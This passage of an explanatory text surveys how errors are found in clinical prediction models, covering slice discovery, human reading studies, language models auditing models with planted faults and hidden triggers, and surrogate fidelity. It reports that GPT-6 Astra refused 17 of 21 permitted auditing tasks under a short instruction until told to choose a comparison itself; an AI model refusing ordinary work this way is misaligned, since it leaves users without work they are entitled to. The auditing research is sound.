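Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time everywhere, so it has no failure regions, and a hospital checks it on 1,000 unrelated slices of 50 patients each. The chance of ten or more errors in 50 cases is 2.45%, so about 25 slices will show an error rate of 20% or more. Each would be statistically significant at the 5% level in an ordinary test, and someone who saw only those 25 could easily think of an explanation for each.

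The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each slice then needs a p-value (the chance of so many errors if nothing is wrong) below 0.00005, which takes 16 errors in 50. Checking the suspicious slices on fresh patients also removes most false alarms:

| Requirement for reporting a slice | False alarms expected in 1,000 slices | Chance of reporting a slice with a true error rate of 30% |
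|---|---|---|
| 10 errors in 50 | 25 | 96% |
| 16 errors in 50 (Bonferroni) | 0.02 | 43% |
| 10 errors in 50, then 10 in 50 fresh cases | 0.6 | 92% |

Checking slices on fresh data requires twice as many patients, so its advantage over Bonferroni in this table comes partly from having more data. But it also gives an unbiased estimate of a slice's error rate. A slice that stood out among 1,000 probably did so partly by chance, so its error rate in the search data will usually be too high.

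The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported slices, rather than the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the p-values and compares the kth smallest with k × 0.05/1,000. A slice with 14 errors has a p-value of 0.000285, which is too high for Bonferroni. But if at least six slices have 14 or more errors, the limit for the sixth-smallest p-value is 0.0003, so they all pass.

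Both corrections need the number of tests in advance, but Slice Finder users can keep asking for more slices. Chung and colleagues therefore use α-investing, which starts with a budget of allowed error that shrinks with each test and grows with each discovery. They risk the whole budget on every test because they assume the real problems will be among the broad slices tested first. If an early test finds no problem, little of the budget is left for later tests.

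Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely with SliceLine because it reports only a few slices, usually sets a large minimum size, and leaves a person to inspect the results using statistical tests. Whether the minimum size is enough depends on the data set. The default is 1% of the cases, but at least 32. With 100,000 cases, every slice has at least 1,000, and a slice with a true error rate of 10% would almost never show a rate of 20% by chance. With 3,000 cases, a slice of 50 is allowed and the toy calculation applies. Reporting only the worst few slices doesn't help, since those are the most likely to have error rates inflated by chance. *AutoSlicer* (2022), a later tool, combines a minimum size with a limit on p-values.

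DivExplorer estimates the uncertainty of each subgroup's error rate separately. It starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, so ten errors in 50 cases give an estimate of 21% with a standard deviation of 5.6 points. This estimate describes one subgroup fairly well but doesn't account for how many others the program examined.

Real slices overlap, unlike those in the calculation, so false alarms tend to come in groups. If diabetics over 70 have a high error rate by chance, then diabetics over 65 probably will too. Several similar slices in a report are therefore not independent evidence of a problem.

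### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Photographs usually aren't labeled with features such as "snowy" or "at night", so slice discovery algorithms for images group photographs that a neural network represents similarly and that the model often gets wrong. A person then has to look at each group and describe what its images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether the model often gets images that fit those descriptions wrong.

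Researchers trained a network to recognise objects in photographs and chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 groups of images. For comparison, the researchers made 20 more groups by picking the network's mistakes at random. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the network did badly. For one group, three students wrote that the network missed broccoli on pizza.

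The researchers then looked for other images that matched each of the 180 descriptions. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the descriptions. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those images was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that kind of object. 73% of descriptions based on Domino were correct, compared with 49% of those based on PlaneSpot and 35% of those based on random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant.

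Descriptions that fitted their groups well were no more likely to be correct. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images in a group, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall. For example, suppose a network misses 30% of all giraffes, and also 30% of the 200 giraffes standing next to trees. An algorithm that looks for similar mistakes can fill a group with 20 of those 60 missed giraffes. People who see the group may blame the trees, although the network does no worse on giraffes near trees than on other giraffes.

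The students also often disagreed. Three students described each group from the two algorithms, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only a quarter of the groups and all different for 30%.

These percentages are rough. The participants were students without special knowledge of the task, and some checks used only 15 images. If the network's true accuracy on such images is 70%, a sample of 15 has a standard error of 12 points, so some descriptions probably fell on the wrong side of the 20-point threshold. Even so, the results are good evidence against judging these tools by how coherent their groups look, as earlier work often did. Johnson and colleagues point out that an earlier study asked data scientists for similar descriptions of an image classifier's failures but never checked whether the descriptions were right.

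Some of the students wanted to try their descriptions on other images before submitting them. The researchers suggest tools that would let users do this and would also search for counterexamples, such as giraffes that the network recognised even though they were next to trees.

### Regions without labelled cases

Recorded mistakes can reveal failures that nobody would think to look for in a model's weights or rules, and show how common those failures are. But they miss failures among kinds of patients who aren't in the records, whereas a doctor could find the temperature model's error for hypothermia by reading its weight on temperature.

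Rare groups are nearly as hard to detect. SliceLine's default settings exclude any group that makes up less than 1% of cases, no matter how many patients the hospital adds. Lowering the limit allows smaller groups to be included but also produces more false alarms.

Labels can hide a failure even when there are plenty of cases. For example, an error tree would miss the asthma pattern in the pneumonia models because most of the patients with asthma survived in hospital.

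A program can at least list the gaps. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe related work that searches for the broadest combinations of values with fewer than a set number of cases, without considering errors. Such a list might include "under 30 with a blood pressure above 180". It wouldn't show whether the model is wrong about these patients, but a doctor could work out what the model predicts for them and judge whether it makes sense.

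## Whether people and language models find errors by reading

In experiments, people who read a model often don't notice its errors, unlike the doctors in many of the examples so far, who notice that something is wrong by reading a weight, a curve or a leaf. In one large set of experiments, showing people a model's weights made them slightly worse at correcting its mistakes.

### A model that overprices bathrooms

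Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for, with help from a linear model. The participants were American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. In its simplest version, the model was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

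Some participants saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The researchers also varied whether the model used only bathrooms and floor area or also used six more features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The first two features had the same weights in both versions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and with one exception the two versions gave the same prediction, rounded to the nearest $100,000. Differences in people's answers therefore had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

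The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers used this weight to choose two test cases. One was a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the model predicts $1,190,000. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, for which the model predicts $1,516,000.

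In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments, seeing the real price after each. They then worked through twelve more, with the two odd ones last. For each apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. About a fifth of the participants had no model.

People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood how it worked. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output followed theirs. Everyone would have done better on average by copying the model's predictions.

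On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who didn't. The difference was small, since the published analysis of variance implies an average gap of about $37,000, or a fifth of a standard deviation. For the real apartment with two bathrooms, the planned comparison showed no significant difference. In a later analysis, the estimates of people who had seen the weights were further from the actual sale price. People without a model did better on this apartment than people who had one.

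The researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices a tenth as high, in case New York prices had confused people. The results were similar. On the apartment with three bathrooms, the gap was about $7,000 on a prediction of about $150,000, or a third of a standard deviation.

The version published in 2021 defines "detecting and correcting" a mistake as noticing an inaccurate prediction and giving a better one, without necessarily understanding why the model went wrong. The invented apartment has no true price, so the researchers could measure only how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction.

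### Guessing first and pointing out odd cases

In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This time, people who saw the weights corrected the two odd predictions about as well as people who didn't. The practice round was also shorter and nobody had to guess the model's output, so the improvement may not be due only to estimating first.

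Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons for the earlier results. People may have been too busy with the numbers in the formula to notice the odd layout. They may also have been influenced by their own guess at the model's output, which was still on the screen when they gave their final estimate. People who could see the formula would have guessed a high figure, while those who couldn't apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed lower.

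The fourth experiment did not ask its 800 participants to guess the model's output. Half saw a red message beside each odd apartment, which said that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asked them to take this into account. Without the message, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less, so guessing the model's output first can't fully explain this effect. With the message, people corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

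These results fit the idea that people had too much to look at. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst at guessing the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices, which also fits. But people learned from the message both what was odd and what to do about it, so its effect doesn't show that they would have noticed the problem themselves with less on the screen. And in both later experiments, people who saw the weights only caught up with the others at correcting the model and never did better.

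The study did not ask participants to look for faults in the model. They were members of the public, paid between $1 and $2.50 to judge one apartment at a time. A participant who thought $350,000 was too much for a third bathroom could show this only by lowering their estimate. The researchers caution that data scientists or domain experts might behave differently.

The researchers' own use of the model is evidence that people can find errors by reading. They could easily see that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they say the test cases would have been harder to design with an opaque model. A nurse who sees a model's weights beside each patient's score is in the same position as the participants. Someone who checks the model before the hospital starts using it has time, as the researchers did, to ask which patients it would get wrong.

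### People who are looking for faults

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) comes closer to testing this second kind of reader. It describes an earlier study in which data scientists explored a model and suggested what might be wrong with its data, such as badly handled missing values. Some tools showed them an additive model's curves, and others used SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. The paper then reports a new test with Mechanical Turk workers, using only the missing-value fault. Workers who saw curves or SHAP contributions consistently did better than those who saw only the model's predictions.

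These workers were also members of the public, so the task may explain why their results differed from those of the apartment experiments. They were looking for a fault, and the researchers had chosen one that the curves or contributions could reveal.

There is less evidence about professionals. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes hour-long sessions in which seven data scientists looked for surprising patterns in additive models and edited the models with GAM Changer. All seven had built such models at work. The sessions tested whether the tool was usable and useful, not how many errors a skilled reader misses.

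Professionals may also trust what they read too easily. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) cites a survey in which a large proportion of data scientists tended to over-trust the output of explanation tools, especially widely used ones. The review adds that people who have spent a long time building a model may accept an explanation because it matches what they already believe.

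### Language models as readers of curves

An additive model is easy to give to a language model because each curve can be written as a short list of intervals and values. Lengerich, Bordt and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Understand Glass-Box Models, Discover Surprises, and Suggest Repairs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the curves of a pneumonia model one at a time and told it to point out anything abnormal. GPT-4 then summarised the whole model from its notes on the curves, because the full model would not have fitted into its context window.

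*Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models* (Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues, 2024) includes GPT-4's reply about the curve for creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. GPT-4 pointed out that predicted risk fell when creatinine rose above about 5, and fell again above about 10.4. It called this counterintuitive and suggested that there might be too few patients with such high levels, or that these patients might have received more aggressive care. A clinician rated the reply as accurate and potentially useful.

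That is one clinician's opinion of one reply. Also, researchers never released the pneumonia data online, but they had described it in papers, so GPT-4's training data may have included descriptions of this model's faults.

Bordt and colleagues also tested simpler skills on 31 curves from six datasets, along with upside-down copies of the curves for the question about direction:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
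|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given point | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
| Recognise a curve that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described nine of 50 other curves as only rising or only falling. Most of the nine were close to that, but a small dip in a rising curve can be the fault a reader is looking for.

The researchers swapped the values for men and women in a model of survival on the *Titanic* to test whether GPT-4 was reading the curves or relying on prior knowledge. GPT-4 reported that being male increased the chance of survival and called this counterintuitive, so it had read the altered curve and also detected the conflict with history.

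In another example, both GPT-4 and the people checking its answer made a mistake. Lengerich and colleagues asked for the average risk of an 82-year-old pneumonia patient. GPT-4 found the right contribution for that age, 0.29, converted it into a probability and answered 57.2%. The researchers call this correct. But 0.29 is only the age term, which the model adds to a baseline and all the other terms before calculating a probability. About 11% of the pneumonia patients died, which corresponds to log-odds of about −2.1. Adding 0.29 gives −1.8, or a risk of about 14%. Newer language models are much stronger than GPT-4, but experts also misunderstood what the curve measures.

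### Reading a network's weights

In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit the raw weights of small neural networks, an ability they called weight-space programming. If they are right, a language model might be able to read a network that people cannot.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, tested this on networks with 433 to 4,801 parameters. The networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans, and a written protocol gives four rules for sending a request to a physicist. The researchers planted faults through the training data, for example by having requests break one rule only when they also broke another. A network could then ignore the first rule and still pass any test drawn from the same data.

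Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, but no tools for running calculations. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 faulty networks and repaired all 16, typically by changing about three parameters. Three of the networks had a hidden trigger, an exception that applied only to a narrow range of tumour volumes, and it missed the trigger in two of them. Of five networks with no planted fault, it judged only two to be fault-free without being pressed for an answer.

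Simpler methods found the faults at least as well as Claude did. A network that ignores a rule tends to have small weights on that rule's inputs, and short calculations based on such signs found the same faults as Claude. However, Nusrat and Nusrat chose these calculations knowing which kinds of fault they had planted. They also detected every fault by comparing each network's decisions with the protocol's on about 400,000 requests. That test is possible only because a computer can apply the protocol to any request. It would not work for pneumonia risk, because no written rule gives the right risk for a patient.

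Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, separated reading weights from calculating with them. They trained networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a relationship in some of them, such as a risk that starts to rise once a laboratory value passes a threshold. Astra had to explain each network and write a simple formula that reproduced its predictions.

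Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 attempts on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it recovered a threshold in all three attempts but an interaction between two features in only one of three. According to its replies, it could not carry out the calculations it had planned. It instead worked out how the network behaves near one typical patient and assumed the same pattern held everywhere.

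Astra recovered the relationship in all 39 attempts when it had a calculator, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It did just as well when it couldn't see the weights and the calculator returned only the network's predictions for inputs Astra chose.

Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that understated the risk for women farmers over 65, as if families had taken some of them home to die and nobody had recorded the deaths. With the calculator, Astra found this group in all six attempts, three with the weights and three without. Astra had no patient outcomes. It fitted an additive model to the network's predictions and looked for groups where the two differed.

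Such a departure isn't always an error, because some features do interact, like the two drugs in the earlier example. Under a one-sentence instruction and without tools, Astra refused 17 of 21 tasks that involved auditing or repairing a network, often because no one had specified what to compare the network with. Liu and Yang accept that Astra's arguments were mathematically correct. The refusals stopped when a longer instruction told Astra to choose the most defensible comparison itself.

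A program that searched through groups of patients found the women farmers in under a second, but it incorrectly put the age limit at 70. Liu and Yang had designed the program's search knowing what kind of group to look for, while Astra designed its own search and found the right age limit.

Other researchers have questioned how much language models can learn from weights alone. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image networks with about 125,000 parameters. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local arithmetic with knowledge of well-known datasets and did not trace how information flows through the network. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reproduced the main points of Takehi and colleagues' report in three days. But when language models had to read the weights of small language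 models by hand, they showed very limited ability and relied on rules of thumb.

### Auditing 32 stroke models through queries

The networks in these studies learned from artificial data. A second study by Liu and Yang (2026), *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, used records from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, a boosted tree model and a neural network to predict each of two outcomes: death within six months of a stroke, and death or dependency at six months. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79, so the transparent ones were about as accurate as the opaque ones.

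Liu and Yang made three copies of each of eight models and planted one fault in each copy, which gave 32 models including the originals. Astra could not see inside the models, but it could send them made-up patients, receive the predictions and run calculations on them. It audited each model three times, and a program judged its reports by rules the researchers had fixed in advance.

| Planted fault | Example | Audits that found it |
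|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a group | Women who have lost half their field of vision | 24 of 24 |
| Effect of a risk factor reversed | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk | 21 of 24 |
| Sudden step in risk | Risk jumps when systolic pressure passes 159 | 24 of 24 |

Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 audits and listed it first in 68 of them. The three audits of each model always agreed on whether they found the fault, so Astra succeeded on 23 of 24 models and missed only the smallest of the reversed effects. Most of the faults were large. The groups and steps shifted the log-odds by 1, enough to reduce a predicted risk of 50% to 27%.

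The prompt didn't mention planted faults, but it defined a problem as one of these three kinds. The study therefore doesn't show how well Astra would find a kind of fault that the prompt hadn't described. A program that Liu and Yang wrote to find the faults found all 24. It also had a list of ten established risk factors, which Astra had to supply from its own knowledge.

### False alarms and unexpected patterns

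Astra also reported many other problems. Of 1,132 reports, a program could check 1,089 against the model itself, and 655 of these (60%) failed the check. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. For a group or a step, the check required an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds, which would raise a risk of 20% to about 24%. After seeing the results, they sorted the failures into three types:

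| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Real on average, but too small to pass | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real but minor, usually a small step. Explainable boosting machines and boosted trees consist of steps, and Astra reported about 20 problems per audit for them and 1.5 for logistic regression. A person would still have to sort through these lists. Of the 24 audits of models without a planted fault, 21 reported at least one problem, and in 11 of them the first problem listed was not in the model.

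Liu and Yang also asked Astra to list relationships in the models that doctors would not expect. Such a relationship might be a discovery or an error learned from noise. The models had learned from patients who joined the trial up to March 1995, so the researchers could test each relationship on patients who joined later. They counted it as holding if the later data showed a statistically significant effect in the stated direction.

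Of the 601 unexpected relationships in the models without planted faults, 68 (11%) held in the 7,578 later patients with known outcomes, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. Some of the others may be real but too weak to detect in that many patients. Still, the closeness of the two rates suggests that many of the relationships were noise that the models had learned and Astra had read correctly.

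An ordinary regression analysis of the earlier patients produced a shorter list of its strongest candidate relationships, and 28% of those held. When Liu and Yang first discarded every relationship that the earlier patients' data didn't support, Astra's success rate rose to 33% and the regression's to 30%. Nearly all of Astra's remaining relationships were also on the regression's list.

Both of Liu and Yang's studies are recent preprints, and nobody seems to have independently replicated the stroke audit. The audit covers one language model, Astra, and one set of patients, and Astra's training data may have included the trial's published results. In independent work, Nusrat and Nusrat also found that a language model can identify planted faults but has trouble recognising a sound model.

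### Reading or testing

For a linear model, reading and querying can give exactly the same information. Suppose someone can't see the apartment formula but can get its unrounded predictions:

| Bathrooms | Square feet | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | $790,000 |
| 2 | 700 | $1,140,000 |
| 1 | 800 | $890,000 |

The first two rows differ by $350,000, which is the weight per bathroom. The first and third differ by $100,000 for 100 square feet, or $1,000 per square foot. Any row then gives the constant. Three queries are enough because the person knows that the model is linear. Recovering a larger model takes more queries and a computer to analyse them, which is why the calculator helped Astra much more than access to the weights.

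Queries can miss a narrow exception, however. The hidden trigger in the radiotherapy networks applied to requests that named a missing structure and had a tumour volume between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, in a range of 80 to 400. If a fifth of requests name a missing structure, 150 random requests will all miss the trigger about 69% of the time. Reading a model guards against such exceptions only if the model's form makes them visible. A small decision tree would show this one as a leaf with those two limits. In the neural networks, Claude found it in only one of three attempts, even though the weights contained it.

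People need an outside standard to find errors, whether they read a model or query it. Here, that standard came from the radiotherapy protocol, medical knowledge and the later stroke patients. Liu and Yang suggest letting a language model propose problems and having a program check each one against the audited model before a person reads it. In the stroke audit, this check would have removed the 164 reports of patterns that were not in the model, and it would not have needed any patient's outcome. A doctor would then have had to decide which of the remaining patterns were medically wrong.

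## Transparent substitutes for opaque models, and transparent parts within them

A hospital can't read a neural network the way it reads a small decision tree. It can instead fit a readable model to the network's predictions and inspect that model, or use a network with one readable stage. Both approaches leave part of the network's computation hidden, so a reader will miss errors that arise there.

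### Fitting a surrogate

To make a surrogate, the hospital runs the network on many patients and fits a small tree or linear model to the network's predictions instead of the patients' outcomes. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) defines a surrogate tree as one grown by an ordinary method from a model's inputs and predictions.

The procedure doesn't need outcomes, so the hospital can also use made-up patients. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) estimates the distribution of the inputs and draws new ones from it. Its trees imitated the original models more closely than trees from CART, a standard tree-growing program, on every problem tested.

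Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's. For classification, it is the share of inputs on which the two models agree. For numerical outputs, researchers often use R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a surrogate that does no better than always predicting the original model's average output.

A surrogate's average fidelity can hide its failures on a small class. If a network labels 3% of patients high risk, a surrogate that labels everyone low risk has a fidelity of 97%. Some researchers therefore calculate fidelity separately for each class, according to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations. *ReasonX* (2026), which presents a tool for reasoning about decision trees, uses a separate fidelity for each leaf of a surrogate.

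Suppose a network predicts high risk for everyone over 70 except those with blood pressure below 90, while the surrogate tree puts everyone over 70 in a single leaf labelled "high risk". If that leaf covers 1,000 of 10,000 patients, 200 of them with blood pressure below 90, and the models agree on all other patients, the surrogate's fidelity is 98% overall but only 80% in that leaf.

### Errors missing from the surrogate

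If those 200 patients really are at high risk, the network is wrong about them and the surrogate is right. A doctor who reads the surrogate will find nothing wrong with this leaf.

The same thing can happen to every error a network makes. If the network is wrong about 5% of patients and the surrogate agrees with it on 95%, the patients they disagree on may be exactly the ones the network gets wrong. With two classes, the surrogate would then be right about every patient, and reading it would reveal none of the network's errors.

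More generally, if the network errs on a share e of inputs and the surrogate disagrees with it on a share d, at most d of the errors can be missing from the surrogate. The surrogate must therefore repeat at least 1 − d/e of them, or none if d is larger than e. For a network with an error rate of 5%:

| Fidelity | Share of the network's errors that the surrogate must repeat |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0% |
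| 95% | 0% |
| 97% | 40% |
| 99% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

The more accurate a network is, the more faithful a surrogate must be to show where the network fails. If the network errs on only 1% of inputs, a surrogate with 99% fidelity could disagree with it on all of those inputs.

These are worst cases. With labelled data and two classes, the hospital can calculate the actual overlap. When both models are wrong they agree, and when only one is wrong they disagree. If s is the surrogate's own error rate, the share of inputs on which both are wrong is

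(e + s − d) / 2

With e = 5%, s = 6% and d = 5%, this is 3%. Among 10,000 patients, the surrogate would repeat 300 of the network's 500 errors, miss the other 200, and make 300 errors of its own. But a hospital with enough labelled patients to work this out could also fit an error tree to the network's recorded mistakes, which is more direct.

The network's errors probably overlap somewhat with its disagreements with the tree. A small tree can represent only broad patterns, so it tends to omit narrow exceptions, some of which are quirks the network learned from noise. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Black Box Models* (2019) trains networks so that small trees can imitate them. On six datasets, the trees agreed with the networks on 88% to 91% of cases. The paper considers perfect agreement undesirable because a network should be able to differ from the tree on difficult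 cases, which are also where errors are likely. A surrogate is more likely to show a broad fault, such as a low predicted risk for everyone with asthma, than a narrow one.

Rudin uses the same arithmetic to argue against surrogates in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so Rudin argues that people can't trust either the explanation or the model. Rudin adds that a perfect surrogate would make the original model unnecessary. Using a surrogate also leaves the hospital with two models to troubleshoot instead of one.

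*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that a program can turn a random forest or boosted tree model into a single tree that gives the same prediction for every input. But even checking whether a given tree is equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, and the smallest equivalent tree may be too large to read.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. This difference may not matter for finding errors among similar defendants, since two models with the same outputs make the same mistakes, but it matters for repairs, because removing race from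 a model that doesn't use it changes nothing.

A surrogate can have high fidelity to a network and still be much less accurate. Suppose 90% of the variation in an outcome follows a straight line, another 8% follows a curve unrelated to that line, and 2% is noise. If the network has learned both patterns, a linear surrogate captures 90/98 of the variation in the network's predictions, an R² of 0.92. But the surrogate's squared error is five times the network's, at 10% of the outcome's variation compared with 2%. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports such surrogates on both artificial and real data, including some that predicted the outcomes less accurately than a linear model fitted directly to the data.

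### Surrogates for a single patient

A small model may approximate a network better near one patient than over the whole input space. The best-known method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, gets the network's prediction for each, and fits a linear model to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original.

In the toy additive model, blood pressure contributes 0.001 × (pressure − 120)² to the score. Near a pressure of 80, the curve's slope is −0.08, so a local linear surrogate correctly shows that a small further drop would raise the predicted risk. At a pressure of 160, the same surrogate gives a contribution of −4.8, while the true contribution is 1.6. A hospital therefore needs a new surrogate for each kind of patient and has to know which patients to examine.

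Local fidelity can also be poor. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fitted local surrogates to networks of increasing complexity and found that the fidelity of linear surrogates fell steeply. Ordinary trees did better at first, but stopped improving or got worse once the network had two or three layers. The paper concludes that linear models can't follow the boundaries of deep networks. Whether they can depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because a smooth function is nearly straight over a short enough distance. A smaller neighbourhood would improve the fit but cover fewer patients.

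### Inputs unlike the data

A surrogate's fidelity depends on the inputs used to measure it. If every patient in the sample has a temperature between 36 and 41°C, two networks can agree on all of them and still give opposite predictions at 32°C. A surrogate would then have the same fidelity to both networks on the sample, but it could match only one of them at 32°C.

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) measured how a simplified model's fidelity to the original changes on unfamiliar inputs. They trained small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to close brackets in the right order. A transformer's attention mechanism selects which earlier parts of the input to use. The researchers compressed the lists of numbers behind this selection to as few as four numbers each, then compared the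 simplified network with the original.

On bracket patterns that had appeared in training, the two networks made the same prediction almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often gave different answers. Another simplification, which made attention select a single bracket, stayed faithful to the original on new patterns but not on brackets nested more deeply than in training. On those, it was slightly more accurate than the original, so it would have hidden some of the original's errors.

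A simplified version with eight numbers helped explain some of the original network's errors at depths seen in training, where both networks tended to select a bracket two levels too high or too low. Beyond those depths, their errors diverged. Someone who studied the simplified network could therefore have predicted some of the original's mistakes on familiar inputs, but not its mistakes on unfamiliar ones.

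In a second test, Friedman and colleagues trained larger networks on Java code. The simplified versions matched the originals less often on code in JavaScript, PHP and Go, though deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. These networks were still small, and the researchers simplified parts of them instead of fitting separate trees. A surrogate tree shares none of the network's internal structure, so it is probably even less likely to match the network outside the data it was fitted to.

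### Checking a surrogate against the original

People who use surrogates can reply that they don't have to trust a surrogate's rules, because they can test them on the original network. If a surrogate contains the rule "asthma lowers risk", the hospital can send the network pairs of made-up patients who differ only in whether they have asthma. If the network's predictions don't change, the rule belongs only to the surrogate. This check would also catch a fault like the one in the Pong-playing tree, which the original network did not share.

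Checking the surrogate's errors against the network rules out those the network doesn't share, but it can't find errors that only the network makes. In the example with 10,000 patients, the hospital could rule out the surrogate's 300 extra errors by querying the network, but it would still miss the network's 200 extra errors.

Those 200 are all among the 500 patients on whom the two models disagree, and the hospital can find these patients without knowing any outcomes. It could list them, or fit a second tree that describes them, and ask a doctor which prediction is right. Together with a careful reading of the surrogate, this review covers every error in the sample, provided the doctor recognises each one. The review is most practical when the surrogate is close to the original, because there are fewer disagreements to check. In Liu and Yang's stroke audit, Astra's surrogates were usually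 closer to the models than the comparison analyst's were, but Astra's were least faithful for the neural networks.

### A readable last layer

Most neural networks that classify images end with a linear model. Earlier layers turn the image into a list of numbers called deep features, and the last layer scores each class by a weighted sum of these features. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 deep features, so its last layer is far too large to read, even though it is linear.

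Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the earlier layers and refitted the last one with most of its weights set to zero. For a numerical outcome, their method chooses the weights β that minimise

½ × average squared error + λ × [½(1 − α) × sum of β² + α × sum of |β|]

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α divides it between two parts. Near zero, β² is tiny, so the first part does little to remove small weights. The second part costs the same per unit however small the weight is, so a feature that barely reduces the error gets a weight of exactly zero.

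On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the refitted layer used only 20 to 30 features per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2%. With only the ten largest weights kept for each class, the sparse layer reached 69.8% and the original layer 58.5%. Looking at only the largest weights of an ordinary last layer can therefore mislead people about how the network classifies.

Because the sparse network used so few features, Wong and colleagues could trace many of its errors to a single feature. Suppose a photograph of maracas gets a score of 9 for "maraca" and 10 for another class, and one feature contributes 3 of the 10 points. Setting that feature to zero lowers the wrong score to 7, and the network gives the right answer. Changing one feature this way corrected over 30% of the sparse network's misclassifications.

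This method explains known errors. The researchers needed the true label to know that a prediction was wrong and that removing the feature had fixed it. The same feature may be essential for classifying other photographs correctly.

They then tested whether people could see what had triggered the feature. Mechanical Turk workers saw misclassified photographs, without being told the true or predicted class, and computer-generated pictures representing the strongest feature for each class. They judged that the feature for the wrong class matched the photograph in 71% of cases, and that it was the better match in 60%. When the researchers substituted a random feature, these figures fell to 17% and 11%. The workers only had to choose among pictures, so the test doesn't show whether they could have named the pattern.

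In a separate study, workers looked at photographs that strongly activated a feature and described the patterns in their own words. One pattern was "chainlink fence", which the network associated with baseball players. When the researchers edited fences into other photographs, the sparse network classified those photographs as showing baseball players. Photographs with a chainlink fence are therefore a candidate failure region, but confirming this would require measuring the error rate on ordinary photographs with fences.

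The sparse network can also serve as a surrogate for the original. One version of BERT, an older language model, classified comments as toxic or non-toxic. The sparse layer treated words for religions and other identities as evidence against toxicity. When researchers added the word "christianity" to toxic comments, the sparse version classified them as non-toxic 74% of the time. The original network made the same mistake on the same comments 62% of the time, so the sparse layer had revealed a fault that was hard to see in the original's weights.

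The deep features themselves remain opaque. A reader can see that a feature adds 3 points to a score, but has to infer from examples that it detects fences. The examples may have something else in common, or the feature may also respond to things they don't show. The researchers used two tools to interpret features. One was LIME, which brings back the problem of fidelity. The other generates pictures that strongly activate a feature. These pictures are often hard to interpret for ordinary networks, so the main examples come from networks trained to resist small manipulations of the image. People recognise the features of those networks more easily.

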